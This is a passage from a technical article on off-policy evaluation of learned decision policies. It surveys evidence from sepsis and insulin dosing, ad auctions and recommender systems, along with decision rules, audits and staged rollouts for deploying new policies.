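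Sun and Tang measured the effect of time-step length on 18,377 intensive-care stays with sepsis. They learned policies with steps of one, two, four and eight hours, then evaluated each policy on data divided in all four ways. Shorter steps mean more decisions per stay, which makes the weights more uneven. During model selection, effective sample sizes reached more than 350 with eight-hour data but only about 80 with one-hour data.

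Across the candidate policies, estimated survival was close to 100% when the effective sample size was small and declined as the sample size grew. This is partly because only 5.9% of patients died. At that rate, a random group of ten patients has a 54% chance of containing no deaths, so an estimate that depends on very few patients will often be 100%. A team that picked the policy with the highest estimate would tend to pick the one with the least evidence. Sun and Tang therefore required a minimum effective sample size, though they had to set the thresholds by hand.

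Policies learned with one-hour and two-hour steps were the most stable. Their estimated survival ranged from 93.5% to 96.3%, depending on the evaluation data, while the doctors' was 94.09%. Seven of the eight confidence intervals included the doctors' figure, and the eighth missed it by 0.03 percentage points. The study gives good reason to question the usual four-hour step, but little evidence that any of its policies would do better than the doctors.

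Dividing the records also requires deciding which measurements go with which treatment. Suppose a doctor starts a vasopressor at 1:00 and the patient's blood pressure has recovered by 3:00. If the analyst averages the pressure from 12:00 to 4:00 and treats that average as what the doctor saw, the state already includes the drug's effect. Shengpu Tang and colleagues studied this error in *Off by a Beat* (2026) and recommended describing the patient with measurements from the period before the treatment.

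That remedy creates another problem when the periods are long. Suppose a patient's glucose is normal all morning, rises sharply at 1:00, and a nurse increases the insulin at 1:14. With four-hour periods, the analyst pairs the insulin increase with the normal morning readings. The high reading falls in the same period as the treatment, so it seems to follow the extra insulin instead of prompting it. Among 12,238 patients on insulin infusions, Frost and colleagues found that resampling reversed the apparent order in more than 70% of such pairs of high readings and insulin increases. Half of the insulin increases in response to high glucose had come within 14 minutes.

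They then tested the consequences on 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes. A simulated doctor adjusted insulin at irregular intervals of ten minutes to two hours, and algorithms learned policies from the resulting records. With the original timing, the two reinforcement learning algorithms produced policies that did better than the simulated doctor. When the researchers divided the same records into four-hour periods, every learned policy did worse than the doctor, and some did up to 60% worse than policies learned from the original records.

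On the records with two-hour or four-hour periods, FQE predicted rewards 1.5 to 3 times as high as the policies achieved, while its predictions on the original records were reasonably accurate. The false order of events in the altered records made some harmful doses look beneficial, and FQE didn't detect the error because it used the same records.

The simulated doctor acted at random intervals, whereas real doctors act sooner when a patient gets worse, so the error may be larger or smaller in a hospital. The result still shows that the way data is prepared can make FQE badly wrong, even when there are plenty of records.

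### When to start vasopressin

The largest recent study of this kind concerns a single decision in septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis. Doctors usually begin with the vasopressor norepinephrine and may add vasopressin if blood pressure stays low. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used data from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals to learn a rule for when to add vasopressin. They evaluated the rule on 628 other patients from those hospitals and on 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States.

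In the outside hospitals, doctors started vasopressin in 31% of patients. Under the rule, they would have started it in 87%, earlier and at lower doses of norepinephrine. Weighted importance sampling estimated the rule's advantage at 31 points (95% interval 15 to 52). The points combine survival with blood pressure, lactate, organ-failure scores and norepinephrine dose, so they don't translate directly into lives saved. The researchers therefore also compared mortality between hours when care matched the rule and hours when it didn't. The odds of death were 19% lower when care matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91).

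Testing the rule on so many patients from outside hospitals makes this stronger evidence than most studies offer, because it reduces the risk that the rule only fits the habits of the hospitals it came from. However, the same kind of confounding can occur at every hospital. The records did not include the source of the infection or when doctors brought it under control, for example by draining an abscess. A hidden factor could explain the whole association if it was linked to both agreement with the rule and mortality by a risk ratio of about 1.46 each. Control of the infection could plausibly matter that much. Early vasopressin may also indicate that staff were watching a patient more closely.

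The result also depends on choices in the analysis. It was no longer statistically significant with two-hour steps or with equal weight on every part of the reward. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio moved to 0.91, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.11. Among the 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended starting vasopressin and doctors also started it, the two start times fell in the same hour for only 14%.

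VASST, a randomised trial published in 2008, compared vasopressin with norepinephrine and found signs that vasopressin benefited patients with less severe shock. That is consistent with starting vasopressin early, but the difference between the severity groups could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.10), and the trial did not test a rule for timing. Kalimouttou and colleagues conclude that their rule needs randomised trials before anyone uses it at the bedside.

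### Trials of learned policies in patients

Trials are easier in diabetes than in sepsis because glucose responds within hours and doctors can correct a poor dose. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, learned an insulin policy from the records of 12,981 hospital patients in China. They trained one model to predict how a patient's glucose would change and used it to improve a second model that chose doses. The second model also learned to stay close to doctors' doses.

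The researchers first estimated the policy's value with weighted importance sampling, and the policy scored better than the other methods they tried. Experts who didn't know which recommendations came from the policy and which came from doctors then rated the policy's above those of junior and mid-level doctors and slightly below those of senior doctors. Next, specialists reviewed the policy's recommendations for 20 current patients at the bedside before deciding whether to use them.

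In the final trial, 16 patients received the policy's doses for five days under medical supervision, and doctors accepted 90% of the recommendations. Average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and no patient had a severe episode of low glucose. The trial had no control group, and patients admitted to control their glucose would probably have improved under ordinary care too. The trial showed that the system was practical and caused no obvious harm in a small group. It did not test the offline estimate, because its main outcome was the change in glucose during the stay, not the difference in reward between the policy and the doctors.

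*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a later randomised trial that did have a control group. The trial compared a machine-learning system with senior specialists over five days, according to the review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*. Patients' glucose was in the target range 76.4% of the time with the system and 73.6% with the specialists. The difference of 2.7 percentage points had an interval from −2.7 to 8.0, which was enough to show that the system was not meaningfully worse. The trial gives much better evidence about the treatment than any offline estimate could, but it doesn't show whether an earlier estimate from records was accurate. To test that, researchers must predict the same outcome in advance and compare the prediction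 with the result.

The other two human trials in the review by Frost and colleagues were also early studies. One was a pilot of a digital therapy for incontinence after prostate surgery. In the other, Qitong Gao and colleagues (2023) did check their offline estimates. They trained policies that adjust the strength of electrical brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, estimated each policy's value from past data, and then tested the policies on four patients during clinic visits. The policies controlled symptoms about as well as constant stimulation while using less energy, and the offline method estimated and ranked their rewards accurately.

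This is encouraging, but four patients is a very small sample, and the setting is unusually favourable. An implanted device records its own settings exactly, which leaves little room for confounding. Researchers can also try several policies on the same patient and see the effects quickly. In sepsis, by contrast, each patient receives only one course of treatment, and the most important outcome is survival.

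## Effects that past logs do not contain

The methods so far assume that the world behaves as it did when the records were made, but launching a policy can change it. Advertisers revise their bids, creators make different videos, and hospital wards fill up. In the formula for a policy's value, the frequency of each context and the average rewards then depend on the policy in use:

$$V(\pi)=\sum_x p_\pi(x)\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,q_\pi(x,a).$$

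Off-policy evaluation replaces only the middle factor and keeps the other two as they were under the logging policy. With exact propensities, full coverage and unlimited data, the estimate is exactly right for those conditions, but it can still be wrong about what happens after launch.

### Budgets that several auctions share

In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) studied Bing's ad system, which runs an auction for every page of search results. They use the term *isolation assumption* for the condition that the outcome of one recorded decision doesn't affect the others. Under this assumption, analysts estimate how a change would have performed if neither users nor advertisers had reacted to it.

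Budgets can break the assumption within a day. Suppose an advertiser has $100 a day and spends $10 an hour under the current policy, so the money lasts ten hours. Under a new policy that matches ads to users better, the advertiser would spend $12.50 an hour. An offline estimate that treats each auction separately predicts $125 of revenue over the same ten hours, a rise of 25%. But the money would run out after eight hours, and the platform would still earn $100. Rival advertisers would then face less competition, which could make their own budgets run out at a different time, as *Counterfactual simulations for large scale systems with burnout variables* (2025) describes.

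An ordinary A/B test would also overstate the new policy's value here. If each policy serves half the users and both arms draw on the same $100, the new policy spends $6.25 an hour and the old one $5. The money runs out after almost nine hours, when the new arm has spent $55.56 and the old arm $44.44. The measured uplift is 25%, although a full launch would bring no extra revenue. Liu, Mao and Kang (2020), in *Trustworthy Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design*, report that ignoring such effects typically causes "one to two times overestimation of the treatment effect".

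They solved this at LinkedIn by splitting each campaign's budget along with the users. In the example, each arm gets $50 and spends all of it, so the test correctly shows no uplift. This *budget-split* design assumes that a half-size market behaves like the full one, which is more plausible with millions of users than with a few thousand.

Another option is a *switchback* test, in which the whole market alternates between the two policies, but effects can carry over from one period to the next, and there are few periods to compare. Liu and colleagues calculated that a switchback test would detect an effect only about 5% of the time, no better than the false positive rate, when the budget-split design would detect the same effect 80% of the time.

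### Advertisers who change their bids

Splitting budgets doesn't fully show how advertisers will respond to a launch, because the same advertiser owns both halves of the campaign and sees the combined results. For small changes, Bottou and colleagues estimate the response from existing data by assuming that advertisers already bid the amounts that earn them the most profit. At such a bid, the extra clicks from bidding slightly more are worth what they cost. If a slightly higher bid would bring ten more clicks for $15 more, a click must be worth $1.50 to that advertiser.

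A platform can't randomise the bids themselves, but it can multiply its own click predictions by random numbers, which has the same effect on which ads win. Once analysts know what clicks are worth, they can work out how each advertiser $j$ would adjust its bid $b_j$ after a small change in a platform setting $\theta$. The total effect on revenue or another measure of value is

$$\frac{dV}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial V}{\partial\theta}+\sum_j\frac{db_j}{d\theta}\,\frac{\partial V}{\partial b_j}.$$

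The total effect of a change to an ad auction is its effect at current bids plus the effect of advertisers changing their bids in response. If a higher minimum price would raise revenue by 2% at current bids, but lower bids would then take away 1.5%, the net gain is 0.5%.

This works only for small changes and for advertisers whose ads appear often enough to provide data. It leaves out companies that don't bid now but might after the change. Bottou and colleagues therefore recommend tracking other measures alongside revenue, such as how relevant human judges find the ads and how much advertisers gain from them. If revenue rises while both fall, the increase may not last.

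### Tastes, creators and retrained models

Recommendations can change what people want to see. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models how content shifts users' opinions, which then influence later recommendations. In the model, users who notice this can limit the shift by consuming less.

Recommenders also change as they retrain on users' responses. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a short-video platform that promoted videos of celebrities urging people to go to sleep. The platform showed these videos to a random group of users between 1 and 5 a.m. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% during the campaign week, and overall use rose by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for weeks after the promotion ended.

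The researchers think the recommender had rarely shown celebrity content to some people who liked it, and that the campaign revealed their interest, so the updated recommender showed them more. Random assignment makes the increase credible, but the evidence for this explanation is less direct. An offline estimate could have predicted the response to each reminder correctly and still missed the effect in later weeks.

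Creators also respond to a recommender's policy. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) gives an example with three creators, who make popular, niche and low-quality content. If the recommender maximises immediate satisfaction, the niche and low-quality creators get too little exposure and are likely to leave, and the users who most valued the niche content lose it. Guaranteeing every creator some exposure keeps the niche creator but forces the platform to recommend low-quality content too. Logs from before the departures still include the niche content, so an offline estimate can count clicks on content that will no longer exist.

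*Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (2022) suggests checking for such effects before launch. It models creators who compete for exposure until no creator can gain more by being the only one to change their content. In this model, more random exploration encourages broadly appealing content, while less exploration encourages creators to specialise. The randomisation that gives logs their coverage could therefore also change what creators make.

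Adaptation can also make a policy perform better after launch than in tests. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, describe a new thumbnail format on the gaming platform Roblox that had no significant effect in A/B tests but a positive effect after launch. Creators may have redesigned their images to suit the format. The paper gives no figures for the improvement, and other changes after launch could have contributed.

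### Overridden advice and full wards

In a hospital, the policy usually gives advice and doctors decide whether to follow it. Suppose mortality would be 15% under the policy's doses and 20% under the doctors' own. If doctors followed the advice for a random 60% of patients, mortality would be 17%. But doctors choose which advice to reject. If they reject it mainly when they can see that it is wrong, mortality could be below 17%. If they reject whatever is unfamiliar, most of the gain could disappear, because a policy can improve on the doctors only where it differs from them. Old records don't show which advice doctors would reject, because the doctors in them never saw the advice.

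Patients also compete for beds, staff and scarce drugs. Suppose an intensive-care unit is always full, patients stay five days on average, and 80% survive. A new policy raises survival to 84% by keeping patients for six days. The unit can then admit only five of every six patients it used to take. If the sixth has a 50% chance of survival on an ordinary ward, survival across all six falls from 80% to 78.3%. An offline estimate based on the unit's own records would show only the rise to 84%.

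A trial that randomises patients within the unit would have the same problem, because patients in both arms would have fewer beds available. Researchers could instead randomise whole hospitals and count everyone who needed a bed.

### Other hospitals and later years

A different mix of patients is the easiest change to correct. In the earlier hospital example, half the patients were severe cases, and mortality was 22.5% if everyone got the drug. At a second hospital where 80% of cases are severe, each severe record should count 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times and each mild one 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times. The general formula multiplies the usual importance weight $w_i$ by this ratio:

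$$\hat V_{\text{new}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{old}}(x_i)}\,w_i\,r_i.$$

Estimated mortality at the second hospital is then 33% if everyone gets the drug and 42% if no one does. The calculation requires data on the second hospital's patients but not on their outcomes. It assumes that the first hospital treated every kind of patient found at the second, and that similar patients do equally well at both when they get the same treatment. The latter assumption would be false if the second hospital had too few nurses or recorded severity differently. The extra ratio can also make the weights more uneven. *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation under General Covariate Shift in Contextual Bandits* (2024) therefore adds a reward model designed to withstand large differences between populations.

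Conditions also change over time. Analysts often give more weight to recent records, but *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (2025) warns that this causes significant bias in estimates of value in the distant future. Suppose an item's click rate was 4% last month and is falling by half a percentage point a month. Using last month's records to estimate the rate four months later gives 4%, whereas extending the trend gives 2%, which is correct only if the decline continues at the same pace.

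### Worst-case bounds

When nobody knows how conditions will change, analysts can look for the lowest value a policy would have under any plausible change. *Distributionally Robust Batch Contextual Bandits* (2020) considers every distribution $Q$ within a set distance $\delta$ of the recorded distribution $P$:

$$V_{\min}(\pi)=\min_{Q:\;D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)\le\delta}V_Q(\pi).$$

Here $V_Q(\pi)$ is the policy's value under $Q$. The distance, called the KL divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical. In the hospital example, changing the share of severe cases from 50% to 80% gives a distance of 0.19. If the distance can be at most 0.19 and only the patient mix can change, the share of severe cases can be anywhere from 20% to 80%. Mortality then lies between 12% and 33% if everyone gets the drug, and between 18% and 42% if no one does.

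These ranges overlap, but giving the drug is better at every possible mix. A team choosing between policies should therefore find the worst case for the difference between them when the same change applies to both.

The distance measure matters too. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2023) describes two quite different patient populations with the same KL divergence from the original. If ages 61 and 90 are equally common in the records, moving the same share of 60-year-olds to either age gives the same KL divergence. The Wasserstein distance is larger for the move to 90 because it also counts how far the ages move.

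Such a bound may fail if the real change exceeds the chosen limit. Analysts can start from differences between past years or between hospitals when choosing that limit, but the next change may be larger.

### Rewards that stand in for later outcomes

The recorded reward may also be a poor substitute for what people care about. Suppose that under one policy 90 of 100 patients leave hospital alive and 70 are alive a year later, while under another 86 leave alive and 76 are alive a year later. A reward for survival to discharge favours the first policy, although fewer of its patients survive the year. *Short-Long Policy Evaluation with Novel Actions* (2024) cites evidence that frequent health prompts may raise physical activity at first but later reduce it or lead people to drop out of the programme.

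*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms. Facebook removed some quality signals, including one against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, their impressions were up by about 0.4%, but after two years they were less active overall. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in a comparison group after three months. Most participants thought such reversals were rare, and more likely with changes to content quality, pricing or aggressive monetisation in games.

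Analysts can also try to predict the long-term outcome. They fit a model to old records that contain both short-term outcomes $s$ and the long-term outcome $r$, run the new policy briefly, and apply the model to its short-term results. This requires *surrogacy*, meaning that once the context and the short-term outcomes are known, the action gives no further information about the long-term outcome.

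Clickbait violates this assumption. Suppose 60% of users who click five times a week are still active a year later, compared with 80% of those who click ten times. If a clickbait policy raises everyone from five clicks to ten, the model predicts 80% retention, even if the clickbait annoys people and drives them away. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) points out another difficulty, which is that users often remain exposed to a change after the short test ends, so the change can keep affecting them.

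Saito, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, relax the assumption by splitting the expected long-term reward into two parts:

$$q(x,a,s)=g(x,s)+h(x,a,s).$$

The short-term outcomes explain $g$, and $h$ is whatever else the action contributes. Surrogacy assumes that $h$ is zero. The new method estimates $h$ with a model. It estimates $g$ by giving old records more weight if their short-term outcomes would be more common under the new policy. On data from a music streaming service, it was more accurate than the other methods that don't need a long experiment. It still depends on a good model of $h$ and on old records with long-term outcomes.

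Simple predictions from short tests often lead to the same decisions as longer tests. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, used the first 14 days of 200 Netflix A/B tests to predict the average effect over 63 days. The statistical conclusions agreed about 95% of the time, though agreement was easier to reach because about 79% of the 63-day results were not significant and the 63 days include the first 14. A team relying on the predictions would have approved 65% of the changes supported by the 63-day results. Those changes would have made up 79% of its approvals, and none of the rest was significantly harmful over 63 days.

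Two months may also be too short. Sigerson and colleagues cite an experiment at the music service Pandora in which the effects of changing the number of ads could more than double between two months and a year. *PROXIMA* (2026) warns that averages can hide harm to particular groups, since a short-term measure that is right overall may get the direction of the long-term effect wrong for some users.

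### Which problems also distort A/B tests

An A/B test measures real responses to the new policy, but only while the old policy is still serving other users.

| Problem | What an ordinary A/B test can get wrong | Live design that helps | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared ad budgets | One arm spends money the other would have used | Split each budget between the arms | Smaller markets may behave differently |
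| Pooled training data | Each model learns from the other arm's users | Train each model on its own arm's data | Less data for each model |
| Adaptation by creators | Creators respond mainly to the policy with most traffic | Raise the new policy's share in stages | Slow, and still not a full launch |
| Shared beds and drugs | Both arms face the same shortages | Randomise whole hospitals | Few hospitals to compare |
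| Slow effects | The test ends too early | Keep a comparison group for months or years | Delays the decision |
| Different sites or later dates | The test covers only present conditions | Repeat the test there or later | Costs another test |

Pooled training data can even reverse a result. Jeunen (2023), in *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models*, simulated five algorithms that learned to recommend 11 items with click rates between 5% and 15%. With pooled data, algorithms that always chose the item with the best record did very well because they learned from the others' exploration. An algorithm that sometimes chose at random came last. When each algorithm learned only from its own data, the one that sometimes chose at random came second to Thompson sampling, which picks each item with the probability that it is the best. Most production models differ less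 in how much they explore than these algorithms did, so the effect on real tests may be smaller.

Signs of this effect appeared in a live test that promoted recent content in a quarter of the countries a large recommender served. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports that recent content also became more popular in the other countries, especially where people watched much the same things as users in the test countries. The shared model had probably learned from the test countries which new content people liked, although a correlation between countries can't prove this.

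Training each model only on its own arm's data stops this. But if the arms differ in size, performance drops more for the model with less data, which biases the comparison again. Brennan and colleagues also simulated assigning each group of similar users to a single arm. This reduced the bias less and gave less precise results, but it didn't reduce the data available to either model.

Other methods keep some of the shared data. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) weights each record by the estimated probability that it came from a given arm. *BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) filters the data instead. In a live ad-bidding test, they compared several versions of a model with a reference version trained only on logs from a period when it had handled all the traffic. The reference version paid 19.6 per click in local currency. The version trained on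 pooled data paid 9.7, and one that used the other arm's records only where it would have bid at least as much as that arm paid 20.0.

The filter's apparently large benefit comes from a three-day test with one advertiser, and the intervals for the reference and pooled versions overlap. A version trained only on its own arm's data paid 10.7, although the other arm's records could not have affected it. Too little data, or chance, could therefore explain much of the difference.

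## Deciding whether to reject, test or deploy

Once a team has an offline estimate, it can reject the new policy, test it on some users or patients, or deploy it to everyone. The best choice depends on how likely the policy is to be an improvement and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### What each mistake costs

Suppose a new recommender will either raise clicks by 1% or lower them by 1%, and would stay in use for a year. Let one unit be 1% of a week's clicks. Deploying a good policy gains 52 units, and deploying a bad one loses 52. In a two-week A/B test on half the traffic, a good policy gains 1 unit during the test and 50 afterwards, while a bad one loses 1 unit and goes no further. Running the test costs another 4 units in engineering work. If $p$ is the probability that the policy is good, the expected gains are

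$$\text{reject: } 0,\qquad \text{test: } 51p-(1-p)-4,\qquad \text{deploy: } 52p-52(1-p).$$

If the test always gives the right answer, testing is better than rejecting when $p$ is above 9.6%, and deploying is better than testing when $p$ is above 90.4%. At Criteo, 56% of the policies that the best offline estimator favoured were real improvements, so with these costs a live test is the best choice for all of them.

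More generally, a test is worthwhile if

$$p>\frac{H+C}{G+H},$$

where $G$ is the gain from testing a good policy and then deploying it, $H$ is the harm a bad one does during the test, and $C$ is the cost of the test. The next table applies this formula to all three settings. The ad-bidding system would make spending 2% more productive if it works and waste half the money it controls if it is faulty. The sepsis dosing rule would lower mortality by 2 percentage points or raise it by 5. Its trial gives the rule to 500 patients, and 10,000 patients would get it in the year after a successful trial.

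| Setting | $G$ | $H$ | $C$ | Test if $p$ is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender, half the traffic | 51 | 1 | 4 | 10% |
| Ad bidding, half the campaigns | 102 | 50 | 4 | 36% |
| Ad bidding, 5% of campaigns first | 98 | 5 | 4 | 9% |
| Sepsis dosing, counting all patients | 210 lives | 25 lives | not counted | 11% |
| Sepsis dosing, counting trial patients only | 10 lives | 25 lives | not counted | 71% |

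*The advertising units are 1% of a week's ad spending.*

In advertising, the threshold for testing a policy depends mostly on how the test begins. If running a system on 5% of campaigns would be enough to expose a fault, starting at that size makes it reasonable to try much less certain ideas.

In medicine, whether to run a trial depends on whose lives count. Counting all patients equally, present and future, would justify a trial of a rule that is probably harmful, because future patients would gain so much if it worked. But the trial's own patients bear the risk, and under research ethics doctors may not trade those patients' lives for the lives of later ones. The requirement of equipoise is therefore closer to the last row. Deploying the rule without a trial is harder still to justify, since even at $p=95\%$ there would be a one in twenty chance of causing about 500 extra deaths a year.

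A team can't read $p$ off a confidence interval, because $p$ also depends on how often the team's new policies work. Suppose 10% of them are good, and 84% of the good ones and 20% of the others score well on an offline estimator. A policy that scores well then has only a 32% chance of being good. To calculate $p$ properly, a team needs a record of how its earlier offline results compared with live ones.

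### A rule based on past launches

In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) derives a rule from such a record. The rule was developed at Spotify for products built on language models, such as a customer-support chatbot, and it uses offline scores rather than importance-weighted estimates. A team runs the old and new versions on a fixed set of test tasks, and another language model grades the answers. This scoring takes hours, while an A/B test often takes days or weeks (Schultzberg, *When Can You Ship on Offline Evals Alone?*).

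A grader can match human judges on every answer and still be of no use for this decision, because better answers may not improve the outcome the company cares about. The rule is therefore based on how well differences in score predicted differences in the online outcome for past changes that were measured both offline and online.

Let $d$ be the measured change in the offline score. The rule assumes that the true offline and online effects of past changes follow a joint normal distribution, with means $\mu_S$ and $\mu_Y$, variances $\sigma_S^2$ and $\sigma_Y^2$, and covariance $c$. It also assumes that the next change comes from the same distribution. If the measured score has an error variance of $\eta^2$, the online effect of a new change is normally distributed with mean and variance

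$$m(d)=\mu_Y+\frac{c}{\sigma_S^2+\eta^2}\,(d-\mu_S),\qquad v=\sigma_Y^2-\frac{c^2}{\sigma_S^2+\eta^2}.$$

A noisier score makes the predicted effect less sensitive to $d$ and leaves more uncertainty. The chance that the change does not help is $\Phi(-m(d)/\sqrt v)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The team deploys if this chance is below its risk limit, rejects if the chance of a benefit is below that same limit, and otherwise runs an A/B test.

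In the paper's example, past changes to a support chatbot raised the offline score by an average of 0.5 points (standard deviation 2) and the share of problems solved without human help by an average of 0.05 points (standard deviation 0.3). The true offline effects explain 60% of the variation in the true online effects ($R^2=0.6$), and a new score has a standard error of 1 point. The formulas then give $m(d)=0.05+0.093(d-0.5)$ and $\sqrt v=0.216$.

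If the score rises by 2 points, the predicted online gain is 0.19 points, with a 19% chance that the change does not help. If it rises by 3.79 points, the predicted gain is 0.356 points, which is 1.645 standard deviations above zero, so that chance falls to 5%.

| Risk limit | Deploy above | Reject below | Deployed | Rejected | Sent to a live test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +3.79 | −3.87 | 7.1% | 2.5% | 90.4% |
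| 10% | +2.94 | −3.02 | 13.7% | 5.8% | 80.5% |
| 20% | +1.92 | −2.00 | 26.3% | 13.2% | 60.5% |

With a 5% limit, about nine in ten changes still need an A/B test, even though the offline score is a fairly good predictor. The costs of the recommender above imply a limit of just under 10%, which would avoid about one test in five.

### Noise in the past results

The offline and A/B test results for each past change both contain random error, which can make an offline score look less predictive than it is. In the example, the offline results have a true variance of 4 and an error variance of 1, so 80% of their observed variance is real. The A/B tests have a standard error of 0.3 points, equal to the standard deviation of the true effects, so half of the observed variance in their results is real. The observed $R^2$ is therefore 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24 instead of 0.6. Schultzberg corrects for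 this by subtracting the known error variances from the observed variances before calculating $R^2$ and the thresholds.

A team that applied the rule to off-policy estimates would need separate records for the offline estimate and the baseline for the live result. If arm A's records supply both, the same chance variation affects both, and the offline method looks better than it is. In Schultzberg's simulations, a correlation of 0.5 between the two errors raised the estimated $R^2$ from 0.60 to 0.98. Using logs from before the A/B test would avoid most of this problem.

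The thresholds are also uncertain when the history is short. In simulations that set a 5% limit on the share of deployed changes that did not help, the average share was about 3%. But with 100 past changes, one history in five produced thresholds that let the share exceed the limit, and it reached 16.8% in the worst case. With 400 past changes, 6% of histories did so, but few teams have that many comparable launches.

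### When the rule fails

The past changes must resemble the next one. Schultzberg simulated a mixture of two kinds of change, one with an $R^2$ of 0.72 and the other 0.02. Pooling them gave an $R^2$ of 0.27, which was wrong for both. When the pooled rule was applied to the second kind with a 5% limit, 10.6% of the changes it deployed did not help. The error can be worse if a team can't tell the kinds apart. In a simulation with a hidden mixture and a 10% limit, 26% of the deployed changes did not help.

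Past launches can also be a biased sample. If the team A/B tested only changes that had passed an offline check, the correction for noise can subtract too much and make a mediocre score look perfect.

The grader can also introduce bias. Suppose a new chatbot raises the share of good answers from 63% to 65%. The grader wrongly passes 5% of bad answers from both versions, but it passes 90% of the old version's good answers and only 87% of the new one's, perhaps because it marks down the new style. Overall, it passes 58.55% of the old answers and 58.30% of the new ones, so a real improvement looks like a small decline. Adding test tasks would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the error. To detect the bias, people would have to grade a sample of answers from both versions.

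Schultzberg tried the method on 183 headline changes in public data from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article on random visitors. A language model scored how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the online outcome was the click rate. After correction for noise, the score explained only 2.3% of the variation in the effects on clicks. With a 10% risk limit, a headline's score would have had to rise by 134 points on a 100-point scale to skip the live test, so all 183 changes still needed one.

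That was the right decision, because the score measures clarity while the outcome is clicks, and a vague headline can attract more clicks than a clear one. The result shows that the rule can detect an uninformative score, but the rule deployed no changes, so we still don't know whether it deploys the right ones on real data.

### Random audits

When a team deploys changes without A/B tests because their offline results are strong, it doesn't learn whether those changes worked. It gets live results only for changes whose offline evidence was unclear. If large offline gains stop producing online gains, for example because engineers have learned to raise the offline estimate without improving the policy, the results of the remaining tests may barely change.

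The remedy is to test a random sample of the deployed changes anyway. These *audit experiments* don't have to delay a launch, because the team can deploy the change while keeping a small group of users on the old version. Random selection matters because a team that audits only the launches it has doubts about learns little about the others.

Schultzberg simulated a team that considers 150 changes per period under a 10% risk limit. From the seventh period on, true offline gains beyond 2 points came with smaller and smaller online gains. The team kept deploying about 19 changes per period, about six of them harmful. Monitoring the ordinary A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of runs. Auditing 40% of the deployed changes, or about eight per period, detected it in 96% of runs, typically after three or four periods. Auditing also reduced harmful launches from 59 to 23 per run.

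Companies that screen policies with off-policy estimates don't learn how the ones they reject would have performed. Testing a few rejected recommenders live on a small scale would show how many good ones the screening misses. In medicine, such tests would be unethical when the evidence suggests that a policy is harmful.

### Releasing a policy in stages

Before exposing any users to a new policy, a team can run it silently alongside current practice, recording what it would choose without acting on it. This reveals software faults, missing inputs and differences between live data and the old records. It also shows how often the policy would choose something that current practice rarely or never does, and in medicine, doctors can review those cases. A silent run can't show what would have happened if anyone had followed the policy's choices.

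The next precaution is to restrict the policy to cases where the records contain good evidence. For example, a hospital could let it depart from usual care only when doctors already choose the recommended treatment in at least 10% of similar cases. The importance weight for a single decision then can't exceed 10. But the weights for ten such departures in one stay could multiply to ten billion, so the hospital should also limit the number of departures per patient. Under this restriction, the policy can't improve on a practice that nearly all doctors share, as was true of the blood-pressure policies that applied only where doctors disagreed.

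Websites then usually expose a small share of traffic to the new policy. *Quantifying the Value of Iterative Experimentation* (2021) describes how LinkedIn's releases start with small shares to limit risk and move to 50% to measure the effect precisely. Engineers may fix problems during the early stages but not after the move to 50%, because the results would then mix different versions.

A test on a small share of traffic can detect only large problems quickly. Suppose a site has a million impressions a day and a click rate of 1%, and it runs the new policy on 5% of traffic and the old one on another 5%. By the rule of thumb for A/B tests, it would take about three days to detect a 10% fall in clicks and more than ten months to detect a 1% fall.

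Teams also need a stopping rule that allows for repeated checks. If they apply an ordinary 5% significance test at ten evenly spaced times, a harmless policy has about a 19% chance of failing at least once. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) therefore uses a sequential test designed for continuous monitoring, and compares ways of deciding when to increase traffic.

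*Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) shows how to calculate the number of users each stage of a phased release can include. The team sets a limit on the total loss and a small probability $\delta$ of exceeding it, then divides $\delta$ between the stages. If $\delta=5\%$ is divided equally between five stages, each gets about 1%.

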